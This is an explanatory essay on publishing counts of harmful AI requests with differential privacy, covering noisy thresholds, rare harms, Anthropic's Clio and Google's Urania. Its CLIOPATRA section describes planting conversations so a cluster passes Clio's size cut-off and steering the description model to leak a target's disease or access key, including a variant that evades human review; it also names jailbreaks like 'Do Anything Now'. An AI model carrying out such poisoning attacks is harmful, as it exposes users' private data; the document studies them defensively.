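A slow rise can look like a sudden outbreak. Suppose 10 people make a request in the first week, and the number grows by one each week. There is about a two in three chance that the entry first appears when 23 or 24 people make the request. By then it has been missing for 13 or 14 weeks. A chart that showed missing entries as zeros would jump from 0 to about 24 in a single week, even though only one more person made the request than the week before. If the company released a new model that week, people would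 probably blame the model for the jump.

An entry can also appear because the service has grown, even if the request has become no more common among users. If 0.044% of 50,000 weekly users make a request, the count is 22, and the entry has a 13% chance of appearing. If the service gains 9% more users and the rate stays the same, the count rises to 24 and the chance rises to 74%.

A moderate fall in a count can look like a complete success. Suppose the number of users who ask how to tamper with a medical device falls from 30 to 20 after the company changes its safeguards. The entry was almost certain to appear before the change and has a 98% chance of being missing afterwards. The company could then truthfully announce that the request no longer appears in its published list, even though 20 users still make it.

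The two lists show only that the number of users probably fell, by as few as one or as many as 33. A published count of 30 means the true count was probably between 27 and 33, and the missing entry means the later count was probably at most 26.

The company can prevent most of these misreadings by continuing to publish a noisy count for every label that has already appeared. Because the label is already public, the company can treat it like one on a fixed list, with no threshold and no extra loss of privacy. Readers would then see the fall as a change from about 30 to about 20. Google recommends the same approach for dashboards that it updates regularly, because rows with publicly known names stay in place whatever their counts are.

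A rare harm usually enters the list in an unusually high week, so its count tends to fall afterwards. For a harm that averages 20 users a week, the true count in the week it first appears is about 26 on average, while later weeks average 20. This looks like a fall of 22%, although the harm's average has not changed. Anyone measuring a trend should leave out the week in which the harm first appears.

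### How to report these entries

The company should publish a range with each count. With fresh noise of scale 1, for example, it could write "24 users, 95% range 21 to 27". It should also state the period, the threshold K, both noise scales, the user cap and the rule for choosing among a user's labels. If it publishes the same noisy count that it compared with the threshold, it should say so and mark every value between K and K + 3b as possibly much too high.

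The range from 21 to 27 covers only the privacy noise. Readers can use it to estimate how many users the company counted that week, but not how many to expect in a typical week. For a harm with about 25 users, ordinary weekly variation has a standard deviation of 5, compared with 1.4 for the noise. A range for the underlying weekly average would have to extend about 10 users on either side of the published count, and even that would be too narrow for an entry that appeared only because its count was high. The company should report both ranges and label them clearly.

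For a missing entry, the company should write "not shown" and give the upper limit, for example "not shown: probably no more than 26 counted users". It should never write zero. It can safely add this note only to labels from an earlier publication or a fixed public list. If it wrote "concealing weight loss from a team doctor: not shown" because the label was in the log but had failed to pass the threshold, it would reveal that the label was in the log, which the threshold was meant to hide.

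Ranges help only if people can use them. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues gave 15 people with data science experience two versions of Wikipedia's page views by country, one with rounded counts and one with Gaussian noise that left out noisy counts below 90. Participants had to find the most viewed page on a given day, give 95% ranges for its true count that day and its average over ten days, and work out how likely two pages with equal published counts were to have equal true counts.

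The participants readily used the documented margin of error for a single count, but they struggled to work out how the uncertainty changed when they combined several counts. Triedman and colleagues recommend tools that calculate these ranges automatically. For a list of harms, the most important combination is the change between two periods. If both counts have fresh noise of scale 1, each has a 95% margin of 3, and the margin for their difference is about 4, not the 6 that comes from adding the two margins. The company could publish the change with its range, as "down 10, 95% range 6 to 14". The U.S. Census Bureau advises readers to add or subtract as few counts as possible, because each one adds noise to the result.

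Several participants also found the version with formal privacy more useful and wrongly assumed that it therefore protected people less. A company that publishes precise ranges may face the same suspicion, and should explain that the ranges are calculated from K and the noise scales and reveal nothing more about users. After interviews with five privacy experts, Triedman and colleagues added to their documentation examples of conclusions that the data did and did not support. The fall from 30 users to 20 would be a good example to include with a list of harms.

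## How rare a harm can be and still appear

In the standing example, a label with 26 users has a 97% chance of appearing, however many people use the service. A company with more users can show rarer harms, because 26 people are a smaller share of its users. The smallest visible rate, which is the lowest true rate at which a harm is very likely to appear, is here about 26 divided by the number of users the company counts.

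| Users counted | Smallest visible rate |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 250,000 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 10 million | 1 in 385,000 |
| 800 million | 1 in 31 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 46 million |

With 800 million weekly users, the method can show a harm that about 3 in 100 million users ask about. OpenAI has since put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). A company of that size might prefer δ = 10⁻¹², which would raise the number of users needed for a harm to appear only from 26 to about 31. Halving ε would roughly double every rate in the table.

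The rates AI companies have published are far above these limits. The rarest sign of distress that OpenAI measured occurred in 0.07% of weekly users. At that rate, even a log of 50,000 users would include about 35 who show it, enough for it to appear.

The table assumes the log contains exactly 26 users with the label. If the company labels a random sample, that number also varies by chance. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users ask about a certain harm, and the company samples 250,000 users. The sample will contain 25 of these people on average, but it could easily contain 20 or 30. Once we include this variation, the entry appears only about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance, the sample has to contain 33 of them on average, which requires either a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 or a sample of 330,000 users.

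### What the 2009 experiments published

From the one-week search log of October 2007, Korolova and colleagues could publish at most about 0.75% of the distinct queries and 34% of the search volume. With 21 queries per user and δ = 10⁻⁵, weakening the privacy guarantee by raising e^ε from 2 to 10 roughly tripled the share of distinct queries they could publish, from 0.03% to 0.10%. The share of search volume rose only from 27.6% to 33.4%, because the additional queries were rare.

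Dick, Joseph and Raman (2026), in *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery*, measure the share of total volume that a method leaves out, which they call the missing mass. For the 2007 search log, it was about 66% at best. In their tests on data such as product reviews and Reddit posts, a simple method with Gaussian noise came within 5% of the missing mass of much slower methods. Earlier studies had found that those slower methods often publish about twice as many distinct items. The extra items evidently add little volume, so a summary of a log can omit them, but they are the most valuable part of a list of rare harms.

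Korolova and colleagues then tested whether the published part of a year's log led to the same conclusions as the whole. They ranked people's fears by counting searches that contained "fear of". The nine most common fears were the same in both versions, though public speaking moved from fifth place to third and intimacy fell from seventh to ninth. Both lists differed clearly from a telephone survey, in which public speaking was the only social fear in the top nine, because they also included commitment, intimacy and abandonment. This is encouraging for common categories, but they did not test rare fears, which the threshold would have removed.

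Another test used a program that suggests search terms to advertisers. The program takes a set of websites on a topic and finds related terms from records of which searches led to clicks on which pages. Korolova and colleagues ran it on the original and the published data for three topics. The ranges below depend on how relevant a term had to be.

| Topic of the websites | Suggestions from published data, as a share of those from the original |
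|---|---|
| Colleges | 12.9–16.1% |
| Shoes | 13.9–24.9% |
| Suicide and depression | 4.4–7.4% |

Suicide, the sensitive topic, lost the most, although the threshold is the same for every query. Fewer people probably used each suicide term, either because fewer people searched for the topic or because they worded their searches in more varied ways. The test included only one sensitive topic, so it cannot show whether sensitive topics generally lose more. It also counted terms rather than people, so the missing terms may have made up a much smaller share of searches than of terms. The surviving terms were reliable, since 99% of the suggestions about suicide also came up with the original data.

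An AI company could avoid some of this loss by giving differently worded requests the same label. Korolova and colleagues likewise suggest grouping similar queries. But a label still needs enough users to pass the threshold, and some seriously harmful types of request come from very few users.

### Many requests from a few accounts

Ten accounts that send 100,000 requests for malware count as ten users. Their entry has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of appearing, the same as if each account had sent one request.

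Counting requests instead of users does not solve the problem. To count all 100,000 requests, the company would have to let each account contribute 10,000 of them. The formula from 2009 would then raise K to about 325,000. K is always at least 23 times the cap on each account's contribution, so ten accounts can never reach it.

Other methods face the same limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, any method that never invents labels can publish a label that only ten users have with a probability of at most

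δ · (e¹⁰ − 1) / (e − 1),

or about one in 780,000. The guarantee hides what a handful of people did, and it protects attackers as well as everyone else.

In real logs, counting users can produce a different ranking from counting uses. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. They examined seven popular jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. "Narotica" was the most used, with 3,903 uses by 211 users. "Do Anything Now" had 2,337 uses by 531 users. Ranking the jailbreaks by number of users would put "Do Anything Now" first and "Narotica" third. The user counts are approximate because the researchers identified users by their internet addresses.

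Some of the most serious misuse comes from very few people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking criminal who used ten cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys. These credentials helped the criminal break into many organisations. In a list of harms, this operation would count as one user, or a few if the criminal had several accounts. Anthropic notes that its cases are not typical misuse, so they do not show how much misuse comes from so few people.

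For harms it can foresee, the company could add labels for heavy use, such as "more than 1,000 malware requests", to a fixed list. A fixed list needs no threshold, so the ten accounts would appear as about 10, give or take 3. Readers would learn that several accounts had each made more than 1,000 requests, though an attacker could avoid the label by spreading requests over more accounts. If each user gets only one label, the ordinary malware count would exclude these accounts, so readers would have to add the two counts to get the total.

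The company can still describe individual cases of harms nobody foresaw, as Anthropic does. Differential privacy does not cover these descriptions, and the company chooses which cases to publish.

### Many harms with a few users each

Now suppose that 15 users ask about each of a thousand types of harm, for a total of 15,000 people. Each type has a 0.012% chance of appearing, so there is about an 89% chance that none of them appears. If one did appear, the requests from the other 99.9% of people would still be missing.

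Dick and colleagues describe the most extreme case, in which every user has a label that nobody else has. Any method that publishes only labels from the log can then publish each one with probability at most δ, so it must leave out nearly all of them.

How close a real log comes to this depends on how quickly labels become rarer down the list. In many datasets, the share of the r-th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/r^s. If s is 2 and 50,000 users each have one harmful label, about 1.7% have a label below the threshold of 23.3. If s is 1.2, about 33% do. With a hundred times as many users, these shares fall to 0.17% and 15%. A larger log therefore helps much less when requests are spread over many rare types. Dick and colleagues prove that for some logs of this kind, no method that avoids invented labels can make the missing mass shrink faster as the log grows.

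### Longer periods

A company can count more users under each label by publishing less often. If 15 new people ask about a harm each week, a list covering four weeks will count 60 people, and the entry will almost certainly appear. If the same 15 people ask every week, the count stays at 15.

In the 2009 experiments with 20 queries per user, a year's log yielded 184 times as many distinct queries as a single day's, and 325 times the search volume. But the published share of distinct queries hardly changed, because people kept making new rare queries.

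In the WildChat data, 45 users used the jailbreak "JailMommy" 274 times over almost 13 months, or about five times a week. Weekly lists would almost certainly miss it unless many of those users used it in the same week, but a single list for the whole period would show it.

Monthly counts make readers wait longer for results and can hide a brief surge. The user cap also removes more labels, because it now covers four weeks. If each of the 60 people has three labels in that time and the company keeps one at random, only about 20 of them will count towards this harm, which is again too few. The company could publish both weekly and monthly lists, but each list would add to the privacy loss.

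### Broader labels

A threshold can distort even the broad picture, because it affects some subjects more than others. In 2020, Facebook released data on web links shared on its site, but included only links that at least about 100 users had shared publicly, with Laplace noise added to this threshold. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the release with web browsing records from a panel tracked by Nielsen.

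Of the links that the panel clicked on Facebook in December 2018, 2.5% led to fake news sites. Among the clicked links that also appeared in Facebook's release, the share was 7%. The release contained 84% of the panel's fake news links but only 23% of its links to non-news sites, probably because people were more likely to share fake news publicly. In Facebook's own data, the share of fake news was 10%. The threshold therefore seems to explain most of the overstatement, though the two datasets also differed in other ways.

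The same could happen with a list of harms. Suppose 2,000 users ask about fraud, with 500 under each of four labels, and another 2,000 ask about self-harm, with 20 under each of 100 labels. All the fraud labels would appear, but only about two of the self-harm labels would. Readers would conclude that fraud was about 50 times as common.

A threshold can also create false trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* found nearly identical rises and falls in Facebook's link data for 46 very different countries between 2017 and 2021. It attributed these shifts to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered how many links passed the threshold.

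Allen and colleagues suggest publishing only the website's name when the count for a full link falls below the threshold. An AI company could similarly count users under broad headings such as "self-harm". Sorting the thousand harms that have 15 users each into 20 equal groups would put 750 users in each group. The headings need no threshold because the company can write them in advance.

The company should add noise to each broad count separately. Boninsegna and Silvestri warn that errors accumulate when many noisy counts are added up. The sum of 50 counts with b = 1 has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1.4 for a broad count with its own noise. Publishing the broad counts as well as the detailed ones would raise the total ε from 2 to 3.

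Readers would lose detail. They would learn that 750 people asked about some kind of fraud, but not that 15 of them had found a new way to defraud pensioners.

### Labelling everyone's conversations

Counting all 800 million users instead of a sample of 250,000 makes the smallest visible rate 3,200 times lower, but it requires labelling far more conversations. ChatGPT was already handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day when it had just over 500 million weekly users, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*. At a hundredth of a cent per prompt, labelling them all would cost $250,000 a day, compared with about $125 for the prompts of 250,000 typical users.

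At this scale, the classifier is a bigger obstacle than the threshold. If it wrongly flagged one user in a million for a certain harm, it would flag 800 people, about 30 times as many as are required for the entry to appear. The privacy method therefore allows a harm to appear at a rate as low as 3 in 100 million, but few classifiers are accurate enough to measure rates that low.

A company that can afford only a sample can recover part of the difference by keeping secret who is in it. Suppose each user enters the sample independently with probability q. A guarantee of (ε₀, δ₀) within the sample then gives all users a guarantee with

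ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ = qδ₀.

If the company sampled about 250,000 of 800 million users, it could set ε₀ to 8.6 when it selects labels and still give all users ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The threshold would fall from 23.3 to 2.7, and a harm that 1 in 40,000 users asked about would appear about 95% of the time.

But if someone learned that a particular user was in the sample, that user would be protected only by ε₀ = 8.6, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 5,000. Three false alarms would also be enough to put a harm on the list.

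### Estimating what the list leaves out

The company can also reveal roughly how many users the suppressed entries represent without naming those entries. It publishes a noisy count of all users who have a harmful label. With one label per user, no one is counted twice, so readers can subtract the published entries' counts from this total to estimate how many users remain.

Suppose the list has 50 entries with 40,000 users between them and omits the thousand harms with 15 users each. Subtracting the listed counts from the published total of about 55,000 leaves about 15,000 for the missing harms. If all the noise has a scale of 1, this remainder has a standard deviation of √(2 × 51), or about 10, so it will usually be within 20 of the truth. The listed counts need fresh noise for this subtraction, because counts that have passed the threshold are too high on average and would make the remainder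 too small.

The remainder alone does not show whether it consists of a thousand harms with 15 users each or 15,000 harms with one user each. The company can help readers tell these cases apart by also publishing a noisy count of the distinct labels in the log. One user with one label can change that count by at most 1, so it needs no more noise than any other count. In the example, readers would see about 1,050 distinct labels, subtract the 50 on the list, and work out that the unlisted labels average about 15 users each.

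At b = 1, publishing these two figures would raise the total ε from 2 to 4. Because both figures are large, the company can use ten times as much noise, which would add only 0.2 to ε. The estimate of the remainder would still usually be within about 35 of 15,000, and the estimate of the number of distinct labels within 30 of 1,050.

Readers would still not know which harms were missing or how serious they were. The remainder also includes false alarms from every rare label, so some of the 15,000 people may have asked for nothing harmful. If a language model wrote the labels, several of the thousand types might be the same request in different words. The company could check a sample of the suppressed conversations, but any findings it published would need their own privacy protection.

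AI companies already publish some totals, but they don't allow this subtraction. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. The company can ban accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so the figure is not a count of people who made harmful requests.

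## Fixed size cut-offs without noise

AI companies that publish data about their users' conversations usually drop every group with too few users or conversations and publish exact figures for the rest, which is simpler than using a noisy threshold. For example, *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to sort ChatGPT conversations under preset labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users.

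A size cut-off is easy to explain and adds no error to the counts. But it doesn't guarantee privacy against a reader who already knows most of a group's members, or who can add members to it.

### How Clio filters conversations

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations, combines a size cut-off with three other safeguards. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information. After grouping the summaries, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. A larger model then writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, also with instructions to leave out private information. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster it judges to reveal private information.

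Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. They tested the safeguards on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, using a model to rate privacy from 1 to 5. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. No cluster description scored below 4. These tests measured how often private details remained when nobody was trying to extract them.

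The cut-off hides rare harms as well as people with unusual chats. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the size cut-offs or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic can therefore see small groups of misusers that a publication with the cut-offs would omit.

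Anthropic also keeps the exact number of clusters secret, because people who coordinate misuse could use it to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

### The 2026 pilot and its privacy audit

In August, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of its pilot with Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All the conversations were from April and May 2026 and from users on consumer plans.

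The researchers wrote the questions but never saw a Claude user's conversation. They first tried them on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Anthropic then ran the studies. Its staff read every cluster description and altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study, including some that described ways around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic later published the same results the researchers had received.

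The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. A size cut-off barely affects a finding that covers half of all conversations, but it could completely hide a request that 20 people made.

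Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. The team had two weeks to try to identify users, with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. Anthropic defined the attacker as a competent outsider who could use public records, social media and the most capable AI models. An attack would succeed if it linked an identifiable person to their use of Claude, revealed something sensitive about a person or a small group, or exposed an organisation's private activity.

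The Imperial team found no such case, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a breach, since many unrelated people used the project. It still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording.

The audit is good evidence that readers could not easily identify anyone from these clusters. But the team received finished clusters, so it could not test what someone might have achieved by adding conversations before Anthropic formed the clusters.

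### Why an exact cut-off can give one person away

Suppose a company publishes every label that applies to requests from at least 25 users. At a meeting of a support group for gamblers, 24 members tell the leader that they asked the model how to hide debts from a spouse. Another member denies having asked. If the leader is sure that nobody besides these 25 people could have made this request, the label's publication proves that the member did.

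The label never appears with 24 users and always appears with 25, so a fixed cut-off satisfies differential privacy only with δ = 1, which guarantees no privacy.

In the running example, with a noisy threshold of 23.3, the label has a 74% chance of appearing with 24 users and a 91% chance with 25. If the leader initially thought there was a 50% chance that the member had asked, seeing the label would raise that probability only to 55%, and not seeing it would lower it to 27%. If the company also published a count with fresh noise, the probability could rise to at most 77%.

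Exact counts cause the same problem far above the cut-off. If the leader knew of 59 people with the label and was sure that only one other person could have it, a published count of 60 would confirm that this person had it.

Few readers know this much about a group. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* shows that a cut-off without noise can protect people well when the attacker knows little and the label is rare. For example, if each of 50,000 users independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a request, five will make it on average. If the label is published only when at least 25 users make the request, the chance of publication is about one in six billion.

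This protection comes entirely from the attacker's uncertainty about other users. The thesis proves that knowing some of the people with a label has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by the number of people known. An attacker can also get this effect by adding accounts. An attacker who made the same request from 20 accounts would need only five real users to reach the cut-off of 25, which would happen about 56% of the time.

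### Recovering a suppressed count by subtraction

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed figure from the published ones. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, sorted by how frustrated the user was. If the publication shows 70% "low" and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high".

Anthropic counts recovering the figure as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. Learning that one of 100 unidentified people was very frustrated normally does not lead to such a disclosure.

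This is reasonable for frustration, but a list of harms contains more sensitive categories. Anthropic notes that narrowing a cluster to 20 people matters more if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming. A recovered count of 1 for "tracking a former partner's phone" could matter a great deal to someone who already suspected one of the users.

Combining suppressed categories makes subtraction less informative. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* covers a release from its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The release gives exact counts for a week in November 2025, and the percentages within each task add up to 100%. A "not classified" row combines conversations that Anthropic filtered out for privacy with those the system could not classify. Readers can see the size of this row but generally cannot tell how many of its conversations belong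 to any one suppressed category.

Adding noise would solve the problem in the frustration example with little loss of information. The list of three levels is fixed, so the company could publish a noisy count for each and suppress nothing. With noise of scale 1, a reader could not tell whether the true number of very frustrated users was 0, 1 or 3.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could extract private information from Clio by planting conversations in the log. They built a local copy of Clio rather than attack Anthropic's live system. They ran it on 1,000 real chats from WildChat, one invented medical chat as the target, and a set of planted chats, and repeated this for 100 targets.

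The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases was in the person's medical history. A cluster needed 50 chats to pass the size cut-off, so the attacker planted 49. If these landed in the same cluster as the target's chat, the cluster could pass with only one real person in it. The attacker also wrote the planted chats to try to make the model that described the cluster mention the disease.

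Annamalai and colleagues built versions of Clio with four families of models. In one form of the attack, the attacker always named a disease, guessing when the descriptions did not help. In a more cautious form, the attacker answered only when a description matched the target and named a disease.

| Models used in Clio | Correct when always answering | Targets with a cautious answer | Cautious answers that were correct |
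|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Without any cluster descriptions, a language model given the same facts about the target guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen version. The Claude models protected the targets better, probably because Anthropic had written Clio's instructions for them. Even so, the Claude model that summarised the chats left the disease in 49% of its summaries, despite its instructions to omit personal information.

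The attack also worked on other kinds of secrets. In a test with 100 invented coding chats, it recovered the secret access key from 56% of them when Clio used Claude models.

The attack became much less effective in larger logs. With five known symptoms and the Claude models, the cautious attacker found the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is rough, because 2% of 100 targets is only about two people. All the attacker's answers in the largest log were still correct, compared with 53% of guesses made without the descriptions. Each study in the pilot used about 250,000 conversations, so the attack would probably have succeeded even less often there. A larger log makes exposure rarer, but an exposed user still loses just as much privacy.

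The experiment also differs from real use because its invented chats state the person's age, gender, symptoms and medical history together, which makes them easier to find and match than many real conversations. The Claude version used Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer Anthropic's latest models, and newer models may resist the attack better or worse.

Across the four versions, the cautious attacker had extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them. The checking model gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, often on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender were common information. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the check made no difference. This helps explain why Clio did so well in Anthropic's own privacy tests, which relied on the same kind of check.

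Because human reviewers might have noticed the unusual descriptions, Annamalai and colleagues tried a version of the attack that produced harmless-looking ones. With the Claude models, this version found the disease of 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the original under the same conditions.

They also tested a simplified form of Urania, a Google research system that adds noise for differential privacy. With the Claude models, the share of cautious answers that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. With the Qwen models it was still 100% at ε = 50, but fell to 51% at ε = 25.

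These values of ε are too high for the formal guarantee to offer much protection, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The noise still helped because it sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. The test does not show how well a noisy size threshold would work, because Annamalai and colleagues left that part of Urania out.

### Whether anyone could plant conversations in a real study

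Anthropic considers such an attack possible, but far too difficult to be worth the reward. The company reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. Enough of the planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample, form a tight cluster and get past automated and human review. Anthropic also considered a malicious researcher, but judged the risk low because researchers cannot run studies themselves and its staff review every study's design.

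Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gave some people the means and a motive for an attack. A researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the details of a study in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not someone who combined the two roles. Annamalai and colleagues also doubt that the number of conversations needed would deter an attacker, because malicious users already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

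Random sampling seems to be Anthropic's best defence. If a study drew one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to send about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Someone with many automated accounts might manage that. But the attacker cannot make the study include the target's conversation, which has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. The CLIOPATRA experiments always included the target's conversation. If the attack succeeded for 2% of the targets whose conversations were sampled, the overall chance of success would be about 1 in 50,000.

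Secret random sampling at this rate protects a single conversation with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, even if the rest of the system gives no protection. This δ is ten million times the δ in the standing example. A user with many conversations on the same subject has less protection. Sampling also does little to stop an attacker who does not care which user they expose, though Annamalai and colleagues have not tested that kind of attack.

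In *Research highlight*, Desfontaines calls CLIOPATRA a clever new version of a decades-old attack on k-anonymity. Desfontaines accepts that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was probably not sharing the data publicly and partly because it used only a sample. The first reason no longer applies to the clusters that Anthropic published in August. Desfontaines mainly criticized the Clio paper for presenting the design as private in itself, without considering planted data or explaining why it needed no formal guarantee.

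### Private text in cluster descriptions

Private text can reach a cluster description without any attack. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 invented conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of them contained a unique string, such as a made-up email address or phone number, that would be easy to recognise if leaked. The system grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained at least one such string.

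When the published summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters leaked a string. Mehta then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used a program to remove text that looked like an email address, phone number or other identifier. No strings leaked after that, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

The high leak rate is expected because the summaries copy users' words. Clio instructs the model to describe a cluster's general content, so the result does not show how often Clio would leak such strings. Mehta also tested the cut-off and the text filter only together. The filter probably accounted for most of the reduction in leaks, because it knew the format of the planted strings, and a cut-off alone cannot stop a summary of 100 conversations from quoting one of them.

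The experiment shows how much variety a size cut-off can remove. The 22 dropped clusters made up 41% of all clusters but held only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests they contained a similarly small share of the conversations.

### What noise and a threshold would have changed

A noisy threshold would have kept the leader of the support group from learning for certain what the last member had asked. A noisy threshold alone would not have stopped CLIOPATRA, because the disease leaked through the written description rather than the count. To prevent that, the company would have to stop publishing free text about each cluster. It could publish only noisy counts of labels, with each label depending on a single user's conversations.

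A label that combined the target's age, gender and disease would then probably belong to one person, and in the standing example it would have a one in ten billion chance of appearing. To lift it over the threshold, an attacker would have to guess the disease and plant accounts with exactly the same label. Even then, the noise would limit what the attacker could learn from seeing the label appear.

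The main drawback would be losing the descriptions. A company could still count conversations about fraud, for example, but outsiders could no longer read a short description of a new kind of fraud that nobody had put on a list. A label written by a language model could include some of this detail, as long as enough users received the same label.

If each user contributes only one label, the noisy threshold would hide fewer harms than some fixed cut-offs do. In a sample of 250,000 users, a cut-off of 100 shows only harms that at least 1 in 2,500 users ask about. The noisy threshold in the standing example can show harms nearly four times as rare. Raising a fixed cut-off, as Anthropic plans to do, makes users harder to identify but hides more of the rare harms, and it still provides no formal guarantee.

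Adding noise requires a much higher threshold when a study asks many questions about each conversation, because every answer counts towards the user cap. With ten questions, Gaussian noise, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold would be about 130 users. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster when they estimate Clio's running costs. If each conversation came from a different user, a cluster of that size would have about a 6% chance of appearing.

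Anthropic's system can also report how many conversations fall into two clusters at once, such as those that concern legal advice and show frustration. Ten questions can be paired in 45 ways. Including all 45 pairs would raise the threshold to about 310 users, and the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 44.

The company could bring the threshold back down to 23.3 by drawing a separate group of 250,000 users for each question, with one conversation per user, so that each user contributes only one label. At the Clio paper's 2024 estimate of $49 per 100,000 conversations, each question would cost about $120. But researchers could no longer see how the answers to different questions were related.

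## Systems that publish usage data with differential privacy

Google uses noisy thresholds on text that people typed or spoke in private, though not to count harmful requests. Its systems differ in whom they protect and where their labels come from, and both differences affect whether a rare harm could appear in their output.

### New words on phone keyboards

Google's keyboard app Gboard suggests and corrects words in more than 900 languages. To keep its vocabulary current, Google wants to find words that many people type but are missing from its dictionaries, without learning words that only one person types, such as a private nickname. The possible words are unlimited, as are the labels a language model can write freely, so Google has to build the list from the data.

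*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that closely follows the 2009 method. Each phone stores typed words that are missing from its dictionary, then encrypts and uploads them. Google's servers limit the number of words per phone, count the words, add noise and keep only words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. In two days, the system found 3,600 Indonesian words that Gboard lacked.

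The guarantee covers one phone for one week with ε = ln 3, so one phone's words can at most triple the probability of any result, apart from δ. Van Overveldt and Ramage do not state δ, the word limit or the threshold. If δ were 10⁻¹⁰ and each phone counted once per word, the threshold would be about 21 phones with a limit of one word per phone, and about 225 with a limit of ten words.

The counting takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the server's operator should not be able to read. Phones allow only approved programs to decrypt their data, and Google publishes the code of those programs. The system also stops Google from repeatedly running the same analysis on the same uploads, because averaging the results would remove most of the noise.

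*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's previous method, which added noise on each phone before the upload. This gives users some protection even from the server, but the total then includes every phone's noise. If a million phones each add independent noise, the total error is about 1,000 times that of one phone. According to Van Overveldt and Ramage, this method took weeks and often failed to find new words in languages with few users.

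For US English, Sun and colleagues give ε = 0.315 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the final list, assuming nobody inspects individual uploads. Only under those conditions is ε smaller than ln 3, or about 1.1. If the server does inspect uploads, the older method's ε was 10 per phone per day, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

### How Urania summarises conversations

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, present a Google system that groups chatbot conversations by topic, as Clio does, but with differential privacy. It takes five steps:

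1. A language model summarises each conversation in one sentence, and another model turns the summary into a point, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the centres of the groups, using noise to hide the effect of any one conversation. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold.
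4. A language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each from a list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A language model writes a title and description for the group from these keywords alone.

In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can shift hundreds of others into different groups. Step 2 solves this problem because once the noisy centres are fixed, adding a conversation changes the size of only one group, by 1. Step 5 withholds conversation text from the model that writes the descriptions, so nobody can plant instructions for it in a chat.

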